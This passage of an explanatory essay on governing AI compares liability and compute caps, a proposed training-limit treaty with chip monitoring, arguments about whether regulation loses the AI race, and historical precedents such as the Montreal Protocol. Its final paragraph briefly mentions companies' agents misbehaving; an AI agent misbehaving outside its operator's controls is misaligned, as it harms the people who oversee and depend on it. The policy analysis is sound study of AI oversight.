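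Liability cannot deter developers from risking a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it, and Aguirre accepts that it is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks. He wants a licensing system to follow, under which developers would have to show that the most capable systems are safe before building them.

The three-part test also leaves some cases unclear. The maintenance agent performs one kind of job, so the company could call it narrow, but it runs on a general model that could do thousands of others. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable and general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

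As a backstop, he proposes capping the total computing that goes into a model's output at $10^{27}$ operations and the speed at which the model runs at $10^{20}$ operations a second. Chips could help enforce these caps if they were built to stop working without a regularly renewed licence and to block connections to unapproved chips. A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. If it returns a signed message within 2 milliseconds, it must be less than 300 kilometres away, since the signal can't travel faster than light.

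These caps are high. Training Grok 4 used about half the permitted total computation, and the limit on running AI corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. By the previous section's estimate, a group of 1,200 agents needs only about 400 H100s. Aguirre says caps would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI capable of serious disruption. He intends his caps mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence.

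### A treaty that limits training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation that Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name. They propose much lower limits, in an agreement led by the United States and China:

- Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's total.
- Developers need approval and monitoring for training that uses between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$.
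- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

Members would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informers. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to monitored sites to confirm that owners are running old models and not training new ones. Members could use sanctions against outsiders and cheats, and then stronger measures to disrupt a project.

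The limit of 16 fits the training thresholds well. At the previous section's rate of $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second per chip, 16 hidden H100s would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about five years, to reach the banned level. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year. After two years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally able model in under seven months. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads to more capable general AI. Members would check this by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills.

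Sixteen H100s are also roughly enough to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model. An outsider could therefore keep running an open-weight model without breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues say governments must act before anyone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run, because controlling its use would require more intrusive measures. Their plan becomes less effective each time developers release a capable open model.

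The treaty makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but its training limits apply equally to general oracles and general agents. A full-scale Scientist AI would probably exceed them. Aguirre's liability rules would reward a company for choosing a restricted design, whereas this treaty would stop the company from training any leading model, restricted or not.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

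### Whether rules lose the race

Politicians often use that kind of estimate to argue against any regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the idea of giving up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are true.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri replies that on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had far more computing power and private investment.

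The second assumption is that rules greatly slow developers down. As a counterexample, Abiri cites a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He accepts that bad rules can be expensive, as American banks found after the 2008 financial crisis. China also has rules, one of which delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

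The third is that arriving first makes a country safer. Abiri thinks arriving first mostly gives rivals the same dangerous abilities a few months later. Racing to build a safe AGI before an authoritarian state does has the same flaw, because without strong security, other people will get hold of the safe AGI and alter it.

His first point is well supported, but it can also support the case for racing. If rivals are only months behind, a country that slows down alone will soon lose its lead. In Kokotajlo's very fast race, a lead of 100 days decides the outcome. Abiri accepts that a short lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage.

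Abiri's examples for the second point mostly concern reviews and tests. Making reviews faster is different from forbidding an agent to act without approval. He gives good reasons to keep rules that impose little burden, such as independent testing, but the burden of limiting autonomy depends on the performance gap.

### When countries have held back

"Someone will always build it" is also a claim about history. Monroe offered to bet up to \$1,000 that Manheim could not find a counterexample. Manheim gave two, CFCs and human cloning, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind.

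The phase-out of CFCs is the most encouraging precedent for a restricted design that does nearly the same job but costs slightly more. CFCs were profitable and had many uses, yet countries phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It helped that refrigerators still worked with the substitutes, which cost more at first, and that chemical companies could sell those instead. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported new emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

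Human cloning is weaker evidence. The 2005 United Nations declaration on it is not binding, though many countries have their own bans. Cloning a person is medically risky, most people find it repugnant, and no country becomes richer or stronger by doing it. Even so, restraint in a related field was incomplete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite wide agreement that nobody should do this yet. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

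States have accepted limits on military technology when they kept an alternative. The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere but let all three countries continue underground. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Abiri also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons but permits research into protection against them. No such treaty has led the major powers to give up nuclear weapons themselves. Aguirre observes that militaries have not created cloned soldiers because they chose not to, and that attempts to stop major powers from getting a technology they badly want have a poor record.

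Abiri's other example is closer to a restricted design. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed to continue under containment rules, with stricter rules for riskier experiments. The biologists could still do most of the work they wanted, and by 2008 researchers had reported no harmful incident.

The claim is false if it means that competition always defeats restraint. Large producers have held back when they had a good substitute or did not much want the product. The claim is more accurate if it means that someone will occasionally cheat. One illegal CFC factory does limited damage, but if a single unrestricted AI could cause a catastrophe, even a treaty as successful as the Montreal Protocol would not be enough.

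AI agents are also much more profitable than CFCs were, and armies want them. Whether governments can restrain AI agents as they restrained CFCs depends mainly on whether restricted designs become as good a substitute as the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

### Laws and accords in December 2026

No law or accord in force appears to give developers a general advantage for choosing a restricted design. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It classifies most AI by use and puts extra duties on the most capable general models. It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations belongs to this group, and officials may consider a smaller model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether to add it. But a developer whose model is above the threshold still has these duties if it sells the model as an oracle.

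The Act requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants. It also exempts some systems that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's decision. This would reward some restricted designs, but the EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Aguirre criticised the Act in 2025 for exempting military AI and for doing nothing to prevent the development of AGI.

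California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It requires the largest of them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, whether they build tools or agents. According to Abiri, China's 2023 rules require security assessments and content reviews before a company releases a model.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help a company notice that its agents are misbehaving, but the company remains free to build them. The maintenance company could replace its restricted service with the agent without crossing any threshold in these rules, and its liability for the damage would still depend on ordinary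 law.
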